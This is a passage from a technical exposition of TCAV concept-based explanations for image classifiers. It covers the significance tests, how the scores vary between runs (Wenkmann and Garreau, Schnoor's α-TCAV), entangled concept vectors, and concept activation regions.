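Such a score compares the class's weights with the CAV, so an analyst could compute it without any zebra photos, and adding more would not make it more precise. The melanoma study found this pattern in the last layers of ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, where each run gave a score of 0 or 1.

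A reported score can still fall between 0 and 1 if the analyst averages over several CAVs. If ten CAVs for one concept, each trained with different random images, give seven scores of 1 and three of 0, the average is 0.7, which is the share of CAVs that scored 1, not a share of images. Concepts can also easily tie. The melanoma researchers broke ties for the highest average score by comparing the average cosine between the gradient and the CAV, which keeps some information that the sign discards.

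The same limit applies if the CAV comes from the logit layer. The gradient of the zebra logit has a 1 in the zebra slot and zeros elsewhere, so D(x) is the CAV's entry for "zebra" for every image. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) reports a TCAV score averaged over ResNet-50's block layers and its logit layer, leaving out layers that failed a significance test. For any one CAV, by the derivation above, the last block and the logit layer can each contribute only a 0 or a 1 to that average.

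### The logit and the loss

The derivation assumes that the analyst differentiates the logit, as Kim and colleagues' paper specifies. According to the documentation of another implementation, PyTorch Concepts' *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score*, the official TCAV code differentiates the softmax cross-entropy loss instead. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the class, so it falls as the probability rises. A PyTorch forum post, *Gradient of activation arrays*, reproduces a function from the original code with a comment that the gradient points toward a lower probability for the class. The analyst therefore has to reverse the gradient's sign to get a sensitivity with the usual meaning.

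The two choices can give different answers. Write D_i(x) for the rate at which the logit of class i rises along the CAV, and p_i(x) for the probability of class i. The sensitivity based on the loss, with its sign reversed, is

D_k(x) − Σ_i p_i(x) · D_i(x)

The directional derivative of class k's softmax probability along a concept vector is positive if the concept raises the logit for class k by more than the average for all classes, weighted by their probabilities. A concept that raises the zebra logit can therefore have a negative derivative for zebra if it raises the logit of another probable class even more.

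At the last feature map, each D_i is the same for every image, while the class probabilities vary. Suppose D_i is 1 for "zebra", 3 for "horse" and 0 for "tiger". If an image has probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 for these classes, the value for "zebra" minus the probability-weighted average is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. If "horse" and "tiger" swap probabilities, it is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. Because the sign can differ between images, the score from one CAV can fall between 0 and 1, whereas the definition based on the logit would give exactly 1. Comparing published scores therefore requires knowing which quantity the software differentiated.

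### The significance test

Even a set of random photos produces a CAV, and the CAV produces a score. To guard against meaningless results, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images. They then apply a two-sided t-test to the resulting scores. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, is that the average score is 0.5. With n runs, the test statistic is

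t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √n)

A t-value far from zero in either direction gives a small p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis were true. A two-sided test can therefore identify concepts that lower the logit as well as concepts that raise it.

Kim and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value threshold by the number of hypotheses, m. They used m = 2, so a threshold of 0.05 would become 0.025. They kept only CAVs that passed the test and marked the omitted ones with asterisks in their charts.

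A very small effect can be statistically significant if there are enough runs. Suppose the average score is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.1. With 500 runs, t is about 4.5 and the p-value is about 0.00001. With ten runs, t is only about 0.6, which is far from significant. The p-value measures the strength of the evidence that the average differs from 0.5, but an average of 0.52 is still close to neutral.

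The test also covers only errors that come from the choice of random images, because the concept images stay the same in every run. If every striped photo in the concept set shows fabric, each run can produce a vector for fabric instead of stripes, and the scores may still be consistent. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues deliberately made wrong vectors from images without the named concept, and repeating the test with new random images would not necessarily expose that mistake either.

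### How others run the test

Published procedures differ in the number of runs and in what they compare the scores with. Li's textbook chapter recommends comparing them with scores from random CAVs, which use a random set of images in place of the concept set. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison using Welch's t-test, which does not assume equal variances in the two groups. The Captum tutorial uses an ordinary two-sample test.

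| Source | CAVs per concept | Scores compared with | Threshold for the p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Typically 500 | 0.5 | α/2, for a chosen α |
| Li | At least 10 | Scores of random CAVs | 0.05 in the example |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 30 unless stated otherwise | Scores of random CAVs | 0.01 |
| Captum | 4 in the example | Scores for the random side of the same classifiers | 0.05 |

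Kim and colleagues published instructions with their code that include an example with two random experiments. This is enough to show how the program runs, but two scores give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation.

The scores of random CAVs should average 0.5. If a classifier separates random set 1 from random set 2, exchanging the sets reverses the vector and changes the sign of every D(x). As long as no sensitivity is exactly zero, a score of 0.7 becomes 0.3, and the two average 0.5. With a limited number of pairs, the measured average may differ somewhat. Nicolson and colleagues therefore use the measured average as the neutral value, and report that it is often very close to 0.5. The melanoma researchers likewise subtract the average score for their null from the average score for a concept.

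The Captum tutorial compares two groups of scores that are not independent, as its printed results show. It trains a classifier for "striped" against each of four random sets, then treats the "striped" scores as one group and the random-set scores as the other. Both scores in a pair come from the same classifier, and their vectors are exact opposites. In one layer, for example, "striped" scores 0.98 and the random set 0.02, with magnitudes of 1.97 and −1.97. So the test compares four numbers with one minus those same numbers. This makes t about 1.4 times as large as it would be in a test of the four scores against 0.5, and the software also treats the eight values as independent. Using a separate set of random CAVs, as Li and Nicolson and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

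The tutorial's main result is still as expected. "Striped" scored between 0.98 and 1 against two random sets, on 50 zebra photos and three layers of GoogLeNet. The tutorial computes these scores with integrated gradients rather than the plain gradient. This method averages the gradient over several points between a baseline and the actual activation, and the tutorial uses five steps.

Li also advises checking that the scores meet the assumptions of the t-test, such as an approximately normal distribution, and using a test without those assumptions if they don't. This matters at the last feature map, where scores of 0 and 1 are far from normal. Li's example, taken from the TCAV code's website, uses Inception V3 with 50 images per set and ten random sets, without a Bonferroni correction. "Striped" and "zigzagged" passed the test for the class "zebra", and "dotted" failed. Related textures such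 as stripes and zigzags tend to have similar CAVs, which may be why "zigzagged" passed even though people don't usually think of zebras that way.

### Stripes, arms and aprons

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on two networks trained on ImageNet, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They computed scores at all the layers they considered in GoogLeNet and the last three in Inception V3. The concepts included colors, textures, objects, gender and race. The concept images came from existing collections and a search engine. Most of the charts use relative CAVs.

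Some results matched expectations. Red was important for "fire engine", stripes for "zebra" and Siberian huskies for "dogsled". In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" also scored high for "zebra", but it failed the significance test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important texture, and it influenced the scores even in fairly early layers.

For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept, and TCAV scored "arms" as more important than the other concepts. This agrees with an earlier project by Mordvintsev and others, which generated images to match what a network had learned and produced a dumbbell with an arm holding it. The finding is more informative than the one about zebras because an arm is not part of a dumbbell. It suggests that the network had learned to associate the class with something that often appears in the same photos.

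The tests of gender and race also found associations that were not part of the task. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". One race concept scored high for "ping-pong ball", which agreed with a 2017 finding by Stock and Cisse. That signal grew stronger toward the network's final layers. These scores indicate the direction in which a logit would move, but they don't measure how often the network would misclassify a man in an apron or a ping-pong player of another race.

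In an appendix, Kim and colleagues test TCAV on adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a network give a chosen answer. They made GoogLeNet or a similar network classify two such images as zebras. One was essentially random noise (100% probability of "zebra"), and the other was a photo of something else with imperceptible changes (99%). The distribution of TCAV scores still differed from the one for real zebras. They suggest that an unusual distribution could serve as a warning, but add that this may not be enough to build a defense.

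Agreement with common sense is limited evidence that a scoring method works. A network might recognize zebras by something other than stripes, and a method that always returned the expected answer would then be wrong. A better test would use a network with independent evidence of which features it relies on.

### Networks trained with captions

Kim and colleagues built such a test with photos from three classes, "zebra", "cab" and "cucumber", and a caption written in each image. A noise parameter p set the probability that a random word, such as "rabbit", replaced the correct caption. With p = 0, every photo of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. They trained four networks, each on images with a different p. A network could learn to use the photo, the caption or both.

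To find out whether a network used the photo or the caption to classify images, researchers measured its accuracy on images without captions. Accuracy should stay high if the network relied on the photo and fall if it relied on the caption. They then learned one CAV for the photo content from each class's images and another for the caption from images with all the pixels outside the caption randomly shuffled.

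For "cab", all four networks had high accuracy without captions and high TCAV scores for the photo. For "cucumber", the networks relied sometimes on the photo and sometimes on the caption. Accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the photo both increased with the noise in the captions. This is expected, because a network should learn more from the photo when the captions are less reliable.

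The result is the best evidence in the 2018 paper that the score follows what a network has learned. However, Kim and colleagues call their ground truth approximate. Accuracy without captions shows whether a network *can* classify from the photo alone. A network that had learned both cues well, but gave the caption more weight whenever there was one, would still be accurate without captions, so the test would wrongly count it as relying on the photo. Pictures with a misleading caption, such as a cab with the word "cucumber", would show more directly which cue a network relies on. The experiment also covered only four networks, and the detailed results concern two of the three classes.

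The 2019 benchmark uses more closely matched images to learn its concept. The positive examples are 100 scenes with an inserted dog, and the negative examples are 100 scenes without an inserted object. A CAV trained on such images is less likely to include background differences than one trained against random photos. The benchmark then compares the score for "dog" between two models.

### What people concluded from heatmaps

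Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could get the same information from heatmaps. They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and used the networks trained with 0% and 100% noise. They made the heatmaps with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages heatmaps over noisy copies of an image.

Each person worked with one network and completed six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two heatmap methods. In each task, the person saw four images with their heatmaps, rated how important the photo and the caption each were on ten-point scales, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

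The heatmaps conveyed the more important concept correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, people either saw no significant difference or chose the wrong concept. For "cab" and the network trained with 0% noise, for example, they rated the caption as more important, although the approximate ground truth favored the photo. People were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one heatmap method conveyed the correct concept, the other did not.

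This should have been a relatively easy case for heatmaps, because the caption at the bottom of an image is mostly separate from the object above it, so a viewer could in principle compare the two regions. The study is therefore a serious criticism of using these heatmaps to judge which concept matters, although its results depend on the same approximate ground truth as the caption experiment.

Kim and colleagues compared participants' reading of heatmaps with the TCAV scores themselves, which the participants did not see. The study therefore did not test whether the same 50 people would have done better with a chart of TCAV results, or whether they would have understood what a score of 0.8 means.

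### A model for diabetic retinopathy

The last application was to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. The network assigns a photograph of the retina to one of five levels, from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most advanced). Doctors base the level on signs such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, and scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues learned CAVs for these signs and discussed the results with a medical expert.

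For level 4, the scores were high for the signs doctors use to diagnose that level and low for a sign they do not use. For level 1, the scores were high for microaneurysms, which are typical of that level, but also for another type of aneurysm, labeled HMA, that is more typical of level 2. The network often graded level 1 images as level 2. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance for level 1.

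The high score for HMA gave the doctor a specific disagreement with the model to investigate, but it does not explain the grading error by itself. A positive sensitivity for level 1 means that HMA raises the level 1 logit, which on its own would make the network more likely to predict level 1. HMA could push an image from level 1 to level 2 only if it raised the level 2 logit by more, and a TCAV score cannot show this because it leaves out the size of the effect. An analyst would have to compare D(x) for the two logits on the same images. Kim and colleagues did not report changing the model to follow the doctor's suggestion, so it is unknown whether giving HMA less weight would have corrected the grades.

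## How much vectors and scores vary between runs

Two analysts who use the same network, striped photos and zebra photos can get different TCAV scores, because each compares the striped photos with a different set of random photos. Wenkmann and Garreau (ICML 2026) studied how this variation depends on the number of random photos. Schnoor and colleagues proposed a smoothed score that varies less. Their advice on how to use a limited number of images conflicts with Wenkmann and Garreau's.

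### Why a vector is random

The source of the variation is easiest to see with the difference of means, v = m_C − m_N. If the concept images stay the same, m_C is constant and only m_N, the average activation of N random photos, changes between runs. Suppose one coordinate of the activation has a variance of 4 across random photos. Its average has a variance of 4/50 = 0.08 over 50 photos and 4/500 = 0.008 over 500. SVMs and logistic regression also give a different vector for each random set, but the variance of their vectors has no formula this simple.

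Wenkmann and Garreau define the variance of a CAV as the sum of the variances of its coordinates, which is the trace of its covariance matrix. It is zero only if every run gives the same vector. For vectors scaled to length 1, it equals 1 minus the squared length of their average, so it is close to 1 if the vectors point in such different directions that their average is close to zero.

The concept images are a sample too. In earlier work, Schnoor and colleagues showed that the covariance of the difference-of-means vector is the covariance of the concept activations divided by the number of concept images, plus the covariance of the random photos' activations divided by the number of random photos. Suppose both groups have the same total variance T. With 50 images in each, the vector's variance is T/50 + T/50 = 0.04T. With 500 random photos it falls to 0.022T, but it can't fall below 0.02T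 without more concept images.

Wenkmann and Garreau treat the concept images as fixed in their theorem, so it doesn't cover this second source of variation. They measured it separately and found that vectors generally became more stable with more concept images.

### The variance falls as 1/N

Their main theorem concerns logistic regression with a penalty on the squared length of the vector. The number of concept images stays fixed while N grows without limit. This resembles practice, since a concept in the Broden collection has about 50 examples on average, while ImageNet offers around a million photos for comparison. Let v_N be the vector from a run with N random photos, and v_∞ the vector that v_N approaches as N grows. The theorem states that the distribution of

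√N · (v_N − v_∞)

approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance. For large N, the vectors from different runs therefore form a bell-shaped cloud around v_∞. The width of the cloud shrinks as 1/√N and its variance as 1/N, so ten times as many random photos give a tenth of the variance.

The theorem has four assumptions:

- Random activations surround the mean of the concept activations. In every direction from that mean, at least some fixed share of them lies more than some fixed distance away.
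- The classifier's constant b falls at a particular rate as the concept images become a smaller share of the data, so that N·e^b approaches a finite number.
- The vector v_N approaches a single fixed vector.
- Very large activations are rare enough for certain exponential averages to be finite.

The 1/N rule for the variance also requires uniform integrability, a condition that rules out rare runs with vectors extreme enough to dominate the variance.

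The first assumption can fail after a ReLU. If a channel is zero for every concept image, no activation can lie below the concept mean in that channel, so the random photos' activations do not surround the mean. This may not matter much, because the proof uses only the other three assumptions and the penalty.

For the difference of means, the 1/N rule is exact at any N. Wenkmann and Garreau also give a theorem for SVMs, but its argument is weaker. The SVM's loss is an average over all the images, so the concept images' share of it approaches zero as N grows, and the theorem's limiting loss omits them. That loss is minimized by a classifier that has all weights at zero and always predicts "not the concept", and such a classifier defines no direction. Schnoor and colleagues raise the same problem for very unequal groups in general.

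### Measurements on four kinds of data

Wenkmann and Garreau tested the rule on images, census data and text, and on models that combine images with text. They varied the number of random examples, N, from 10 to as many as 300, trained ten CAVs at each setting, and repeated the procedure up to ten times. They fitted a curve of the form a/N + b to the variance, where b is the variance that remains however large N becomes.

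The table gives values from the fitted curves for the second of ResNet-50's four blocks, with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". For the TCAV score, it gives the standard deviation, which is the square root of the fitted variance.

| Estimator | Vector variance, N = 10 | Vector variance, N = 200 | Score's standard deviation, N = 10 | Score's standard deviation, N = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
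| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.073 | 0.039 |
| SVM | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.069 | 0.056 |
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.068 | 0.023 |

The variance of the difference of means closely follows the 1/N rule. The variance of the SVM, the default in the original TCAV code, levels off at about 0.49, so adding random photos beyond 200 would hardly reduce it. Schmalwasser and colleagues also found that FastCAV, which gives the same direction as the difference of means, was more stable than an SVM when they drew 30 random sets for each concept.

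In further tests on the census data, the classifier's random starting point made almost no difference. A stronger penalty on the weights reduced the variance but risked changing what the vector measures.

The scores in the table vary little, but scores from other models were much less stable. For a network that predicts income from census data, the TCAV score for "male" in one hidden layer, computed with SVM vectors, had a fitted variance of 0.23 with 10 random examples and still 0.10 with 300. The largest possible variance for a number between 0 and 1 is 0.25. A variance of 0.10 means a standard deviation of 0.32, so an analyst would learn very little from a single score from that layer.

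### Images near zero

The concept sensitivity D(x) is the dot product of the vector with a gradient that does not change between runs, so its variance also falls as 1/N. The TCAV score, however, uses only the sign of D(x). This sign is the same in nearly every run if an image's sensitivity is far from zero, but it can change with each new random set if the sensitivity is close to zero. Wenkmann and Garreau call images with sensitivity close to zero "borderline points" and argue intuitively, but without proof, that they can keep the variance of the score roughly constant as N grows.

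Schnoor and colleagues make the argument more precise by modeling D(x), for one image, as normally distributed across runs with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The ratio μ/τ is the standardized signal, and D(x) is positive with probability Φ(μ/τ), where Φ(u) is the share of a standard normal distribution below u. If μ is exactly zero, the image counts as positive in half of all runs, whatever N is, and the variance stays at 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25.

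If μ is not zero, the variance eventually vanishes, but this can take thousands of random photos. If the standardized signal is 0.1 with 50 random photos, D(x) is positive in 54% of runs. The signal must reach 1.96 for D(x) to be positive in 97.5% of runs. Because the signal grows with the square root of N, that takes about 19,000 random photos. The variance from such an image therefore looks constant over the range of N that people use.

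Testing more zebra photos does not solve the problem of variation between runs, because all the photos in a run share the same CAV, and an error in that vector shifts many of their sensitivities together. At the last feature map of ResNet-50, where D(x) is the same for every image, the score for a borderline concept jumps between 0 and 1 across runs.

### Averaging over runs

Kim and colleagues already dealt with this variation by training many CAVs and averaging their scores. If the runs use separate random photos and each score has variance σ², the average of s scores has variance σ²/s. Wenkmann and Garreau tested this by splitting 2,000 random rows of census data into subsets and training one CAV on each. The average score became more stable as they increased the number of subsets, even though each CAV had fewer examples.

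According to their fitted curve for logistic regression on ResNet-50, one run with 200 random photos gives a standard deviation of 0.039, while averaging four runs with 50 photos each gives about 0.023. However, doubling the number of subsets increased computing time by a factor of about 1.5 in the Captum library.

Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend several independent runs for a stable TCAV score, each with a modest number of random examples. For a stable vector, such as one used to correct a bias in the network, they recommend more random examples per run. They do not give one best number, because the trade-off depends on the classifier, its penalty, the scaling of the activations and the software.

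### A smoothed score

Schnoor and colleagues address the borderline images by replacing the yes-or-no count. In their method, α-TCAV, an image contributes

Φ(α · D(x))

instead of 1 or 0, and the class score is the average over its images. An image with a sensitivity near zero contributes about 0.5, so a small change in the vector changes the score only slightly. The parameter α sets how steeply the contribution rises from 0 to 1. With α close to zero, every image contributes about 0.5, and as α grows without limit the method becomes ordinary TCAV.

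They recommend setting α separately for each image and give two choices. The calibrated choice is α = 1/τ, so the image contributes Φ(D(x)/τ). If the analyst starts with no preference for any value of the image's mean sensitivity μ, this is the probability that μ is positive given the observed D(x). The other choice, α = 1/(τ√(s − 1)), gives a flatter curve whose expected value matches the average of s ordinary runs.

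An analyst who uses the difference of means can estimate τ from a single run. Let g be the gradient of the logit for image x. By the definition of the vector, D(x) is the average of g · z over the concept activations z minus its average over the random ones. (The vector keeps its original length here, since rescaling it would change D(x) and τ by the same factor.) The variance of this difference is

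τ² = (variance of g · z among the concept images)/n_C + (variance of g · z among the random images)/N

where n_C is the number of concept images. The ratio D(x)/τ is therefore the statistic of a Welch t-test that compares the two groups along the gradient, and the calibrated contribution is approximately one minus the p-value of a one-sided test. An image contributes 0.98 when the evidence for a positive sensitivity is strong, and 0.6 when it is weak.

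### One image with a weak signal

Suppose a vector computed from all the available images has a standardized signal of 0.4 for one zebra photo. The concept truly raises the logit, so the photo would count as 1 if there were no sampling noise.

Ordinary TCAV counts it as positive with probability Φ(0.4) = 0.66. The variance is 0.66 · 0.34, or about 0.23, which is close to the maximum of 0.25.

Now suppose the analyst divides the images into five batches and averages the five scores. Each vector uses a fifth of the images, so its noise is √5 times larger and the signal falls to 0.4/√5 = 0.18. The photo counts as positive in each run with probability Φ(0.18) = 0.57, and the average has a variance of 0.57 · 0.43/5, or about 0.05. Splitting the images and averaging the scores makes the result much more stable but moves its expected value toward the neutral 0.5.

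The expected calibrated score is Φ(0.4/√2) = 0.61. The last column of the table gives the average squared distance from the correct answer of 1, which is the variance plus the squared error of the expected score.

| Method | Expected score | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV, one vector | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Average of five batches | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Calibrated α-TCAV | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
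| α-TCAV matched to five batches | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

The calibrated score varies more than the five-run average, but a calibrated score of 0.61 can be read as a probability. The matched version has the same expected score as the five-run average and about a third less variance. The signal is so weak that none of these methods does much better than always answering 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25.

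Dividing the images among five runs is a clear disadvantage when the signal is strong. If the standardized signal is 3, ordinary TCAV counts the photo as positive 99.9% of the time, but the expected five-run average is only 0.91, compared with 0.98 for the calibrated score.

### The test on bird photos

Schnoor and colleagues tested the methods on CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photos labeled by species and attributes. They froze a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and trained a new classifier head on it three times, with different random seeds. They scored ten attributes for ten species, using vectors computed by the difference of means from 40, 160 or 400 images. For each setting, they drew the images 250 times and applied all the methods to the same draws, with five batches for the averaged score.

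Ordinary TCAV varied the most at every number of images. The matched version of α-TCAV varied the least and stayed close to the expected score of the five-run average, as the theory predicts. The variance of the vectors fell approximately as 1/N, while that of the class scores generally fell more slowly. Smoothing mainly changed the size and uncertainty of the scores and hardly changed the ranking of the attributes.

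To check the scores for single images, the researchers computed a reference vector from a separate, larger set of photos and compared each score with the sign of the image's sensitivity along that vector. The calibrated score did best when the reference pooled all the birds with and without an attribute. The comparison included only images whose reference sign was statistically clear, so it left out many of the borderline images, which cause most of the instability.

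### Several runs or one

Both groups of researchers would use all the images in one run to get a stable vector. For a stable score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend several smaller runs, while Schnoor and colleagues recommend computing one vector from all the images and using a smoothed score.

Wenkmann and Garreau keep the yes-or-no count and look for the way to minimize its variance. They assume that the variance of a single score hardly depends on N, so smaller random sets barely increase it, and they do not count the shift toward 0.5 as an error. They also assume that random photos are plentiful. In that case, each of five runs could use as many photos as the single run in the example above. If all the noise comes from the random photos, the average still has an expected score of 0.66, with a variance of 0.045. Pooling the five sets into one vector would instead raise the signal to 0.89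 and the expected ordinary score to 0.81, with a variance of 0.15. Pooling therefore gives the right sign more often in this example, but its score varies more than the average does.

Schnoor and colleagues prove that the matched score never varies more than the averaged one, assuming a fixed budget, normally distributed sensitivities and a known covariance for the vector. This result may not hold exactly when the analyst has to estimate the covariance. They also divide the concept images among the batches, whereas Kim and colleagues reuse all the concept images in every run, so Kim and colleagues' procedure loses less of the signal than the example suggests.

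The smoothed score seems better for difference-of-means vectors because one run provides both the vector and its uncertainty. SVM vectors have no comparably simple formula for τ. Estimating τ from repeated runs would undo much of the reduction in computation, so averaging is still more practical for SVM vectors.

### Stable scores from the wrong direction

More images bring the vector closer to v_∞, but v_∞ depends on which concept images and pool of random photos the analyst chose. In the bird experiment, some attributes are more common in certain species, so a vector from photos pooled across species partly represents the species. Schnoor and colleagues therefore computed another reference by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaging the differences.

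The share of images with positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two references. Some smoothed scores had slightly larger errors relative to the species-balanced reference as the number of images increased. The vectors were converging on the pooled direction, and with less noise, the distance between that direction and the balanced one became more visible.

Averaging and smoothing do not correct a vector that mixes two properties, because the vector from every run contains the same mixture. Nicolson and colleagues warn that such entanglement can produce misleading explanations.

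## When a score shows that a model uses a concept

Suppose "striped" has a TCAV score of 0.95 for "zebra", and the score passes the significance test and hardly varies between runs. An analyst would like to conclude that the network uses stripes to recognize zebras. If that is true, removing the stripes from zebra photos and changing nothing else should lower the zebra logit. To get from the score to this conclusion, the analyst needs four premises:

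1. The concept images differ from the comparison images only in the concept.
2. The layer represents the concept as a single direction.
3. The direction means the same thing in other layers and at every position in the image.
4. A small step along the direction has the same kind of effect as a real change in the image.

Researchers have found networks and datasets in which each of these is false.

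### Images that differ in more than the concept

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied a ResNet-18 that sorts photos into 365 kinds of scene, such as "bedroom" and "corn field". CAVs for 32 concepts were learned twice, once from each of two photo collections with labeled objects, ADE20k and Pascal. Both sets of vectors detected their concepts well, ranking a photo with the concept above one without it about 92% of the time for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal, where guessing would give 50%. But the two vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular on average, with a cosine similarity of about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock".

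Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections' contents are the cause. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal photos but only 0.5% of ADE20k photos. The choice of collection also changed the results of a simpler method, which predicts the network's output from the object labels. "Dog" was one of the most important concepts for "corn field" with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

The low similarity probably exaggerates the problem. Even two vectors from the same collection would differ slightly because of sampling noise, and a classifier's weights also cancel distractors, which differ between collections. Two quite different vectors can give a class the same TCAV score. Even so, the CAV for rock clearly depends on the collection as well as the network. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, though they acknowledge that few datasets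 have concept labels.

They also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. They measured this with normalized average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images, adjusted for how common each label is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. The class "bathroom" scored 43%, while the concepts "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" scored 40%, 19% and 11%. If a network recognizes bathrooms much better than bathtubs, it probably does not recognize bathrooms mainly by their bathtubs. But the comparison favors the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognize them, while each concept had only a linear classifier trained on fixed activations.

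Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV for one concept entangled with a second concept if images with the second concept lie farther along the vector than images without it. To study entanglement, they created Elements, a synthetic dataset in which each image contains four shapes and the researcher sets the rules for color, shape, texture and position. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles".

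Networks were trained on three versions of the dataset. In the first, every combination of color, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, only triangles could be red and every triangle was red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were not positively similar in the first version and were slightly similar in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. CAVs for mutually exclusive colors often pointed in partly opposite directions, so a CAV for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

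For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers in the first version. In the second, "red" scored high too, although color has nothing to do with the class. This score can't show whether the network uses red, because every red shape in the second version is a triangle, and the classifier trained on the probe images for "red" can learn from shape as well as color. Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network used red, because it made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images with striped triangles. But a network that treated red as extra evidence for a triangle would have made no mistakes either. Showing the network striped red squares would be a better test.

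Choosing different comparison images does not always help. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma and learned CAVs for signs that dermatologists look for, using 70 images per concept. With random comparison images, the linear classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate. With images that experts had labeled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%, but vectors with opposite meanings now resembled each other. The vector for regular blood vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular blood vessels, and zero or negative similarity with every other vector. The researchers attribute this to using the same comparison images for both vectors.

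Many of the TCAV scores for these signs still agreed across layers, and irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. But Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores. An analyst who looked only at the scores would have had no reason to doubt them.

Correlations in the images can make a network appear to use something it has never encountered. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) found in *ICON decomposition* that CAV methods gave importance to an artifact that was absent from the network's training data but correlated with the diagnosis in the audit images. The source of the concept images also matters, because people can manipulate the scores by altering them, as Brown and Kvinge (2022) showed in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*.

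A defender of CAVs can reply that better images would solve most of these problems. If analysts can edit images, the comparison set can show the same scenes without the concept, as in the 2019 benchmark that inserted dogs into scenes. If they can't, they can train a relative CAV on one concept against another, which removes what the two share. For the melanoma network, a vector trained on irregular against regular blood vessels would fit the medical question better than two vectors each trained against images labeled "absent".

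Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts before interpreting any score, to check that they differ where they should. This can mean computing many vectors, and people have trouble with long lists of concepts. In a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants recognized 72% of the concepts present in a photo when checking for 8 concepts, but only 57% when checking for 32.

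### Concepts that are not a single direction

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that a network need not separate striped from plain images with a hyperplane, because it is trained on class labels, not concept labels. The classes in their example are tigers, lions, zebras and cows. Suppose a layer has two coordinates and places each class at a different corner of a square.

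| Animal | a_1 | a_2 | Striped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Lion | 1 | −1 | No |
| Zebra | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| Cow | −1 | 1 | No |

A linear head can classify all four. For example, the tiger logit could be a_1 + a_2 and the zebra logit −a_1 − a_2, so that each is highest at its own corner. But the striped animals are at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the two plain animals, so a linear classifier for "striped" can get at most three of the four right. The difference of means fails because both groups have their mean at (0, 0), which makes the vector zero.

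Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept as a region of the activation space. They start with a kernel κ, a function that is large when two activations are close together and small when they are far apart. The concept density at an activation z is

ρ(z) = (average of κ(z, z_i) over the concept images) − (average of κ(z, z_i) over the comparison images)

The density is positive where concept images are more concentrated than non-concept images. In the example, with κ equal to e raised to minus the squared distance, the density is about 0.48 at the tiger and zebra corners and −0.48 at the lion and cow corners. In practice, an SVM trained with this kernel draws the boundary, which avoids comparing each new activation with every example. The resulting concept activation region (CAR) can consist of several separate clusters.

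Concept activation regions (CARs) detected concepts in new examples substantially better than linear classifiers did, especially in the networks' last layers. The tests covered networks for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and bird photos, with 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept.

TCAR, a replacement for the TCAV score, is the share of a class's images whose activations lie in the concept's region. Its correlation with the share of the class's images in which people had marked the concept was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. For TCAV, the correlations were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52. For example, TCAV linked yellow wings to American crows, which are black.

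However, TCAV was not designed to measure this, and the TCAR score doesn't involve the classifier head. If two networks had the same layers up to the chosen one, but only one network's head used stripes, both would get the same TCAR score for stripes. The high correlations show that CARs are good at detecting concepts in a layer, but they are not evidence that the network uses those concepts.

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, drop the assumption of a single direction but keep the head. They train a second model, g, that predicts the concept from the activation and may be non-linear. For an image with activation z, the concept gradient (CG) is

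CG(x) = ∇g(z) · ∇h_{l,k}(z) / ‖∇g(z)‖²

The formula follows from the chain rule. If a layer had one coordinate a, the logit would change with the concept at a rate equal to the logit's slope in a divided by the concept's slope in a. With many coordinates, ∇g(z)/‖∇g(z)‖² is the shortest step that raises the predicted concept by one unit, provided the changes are small enough for the linear approximation to be accurate. CG is the rate at which the logit changes along that step.

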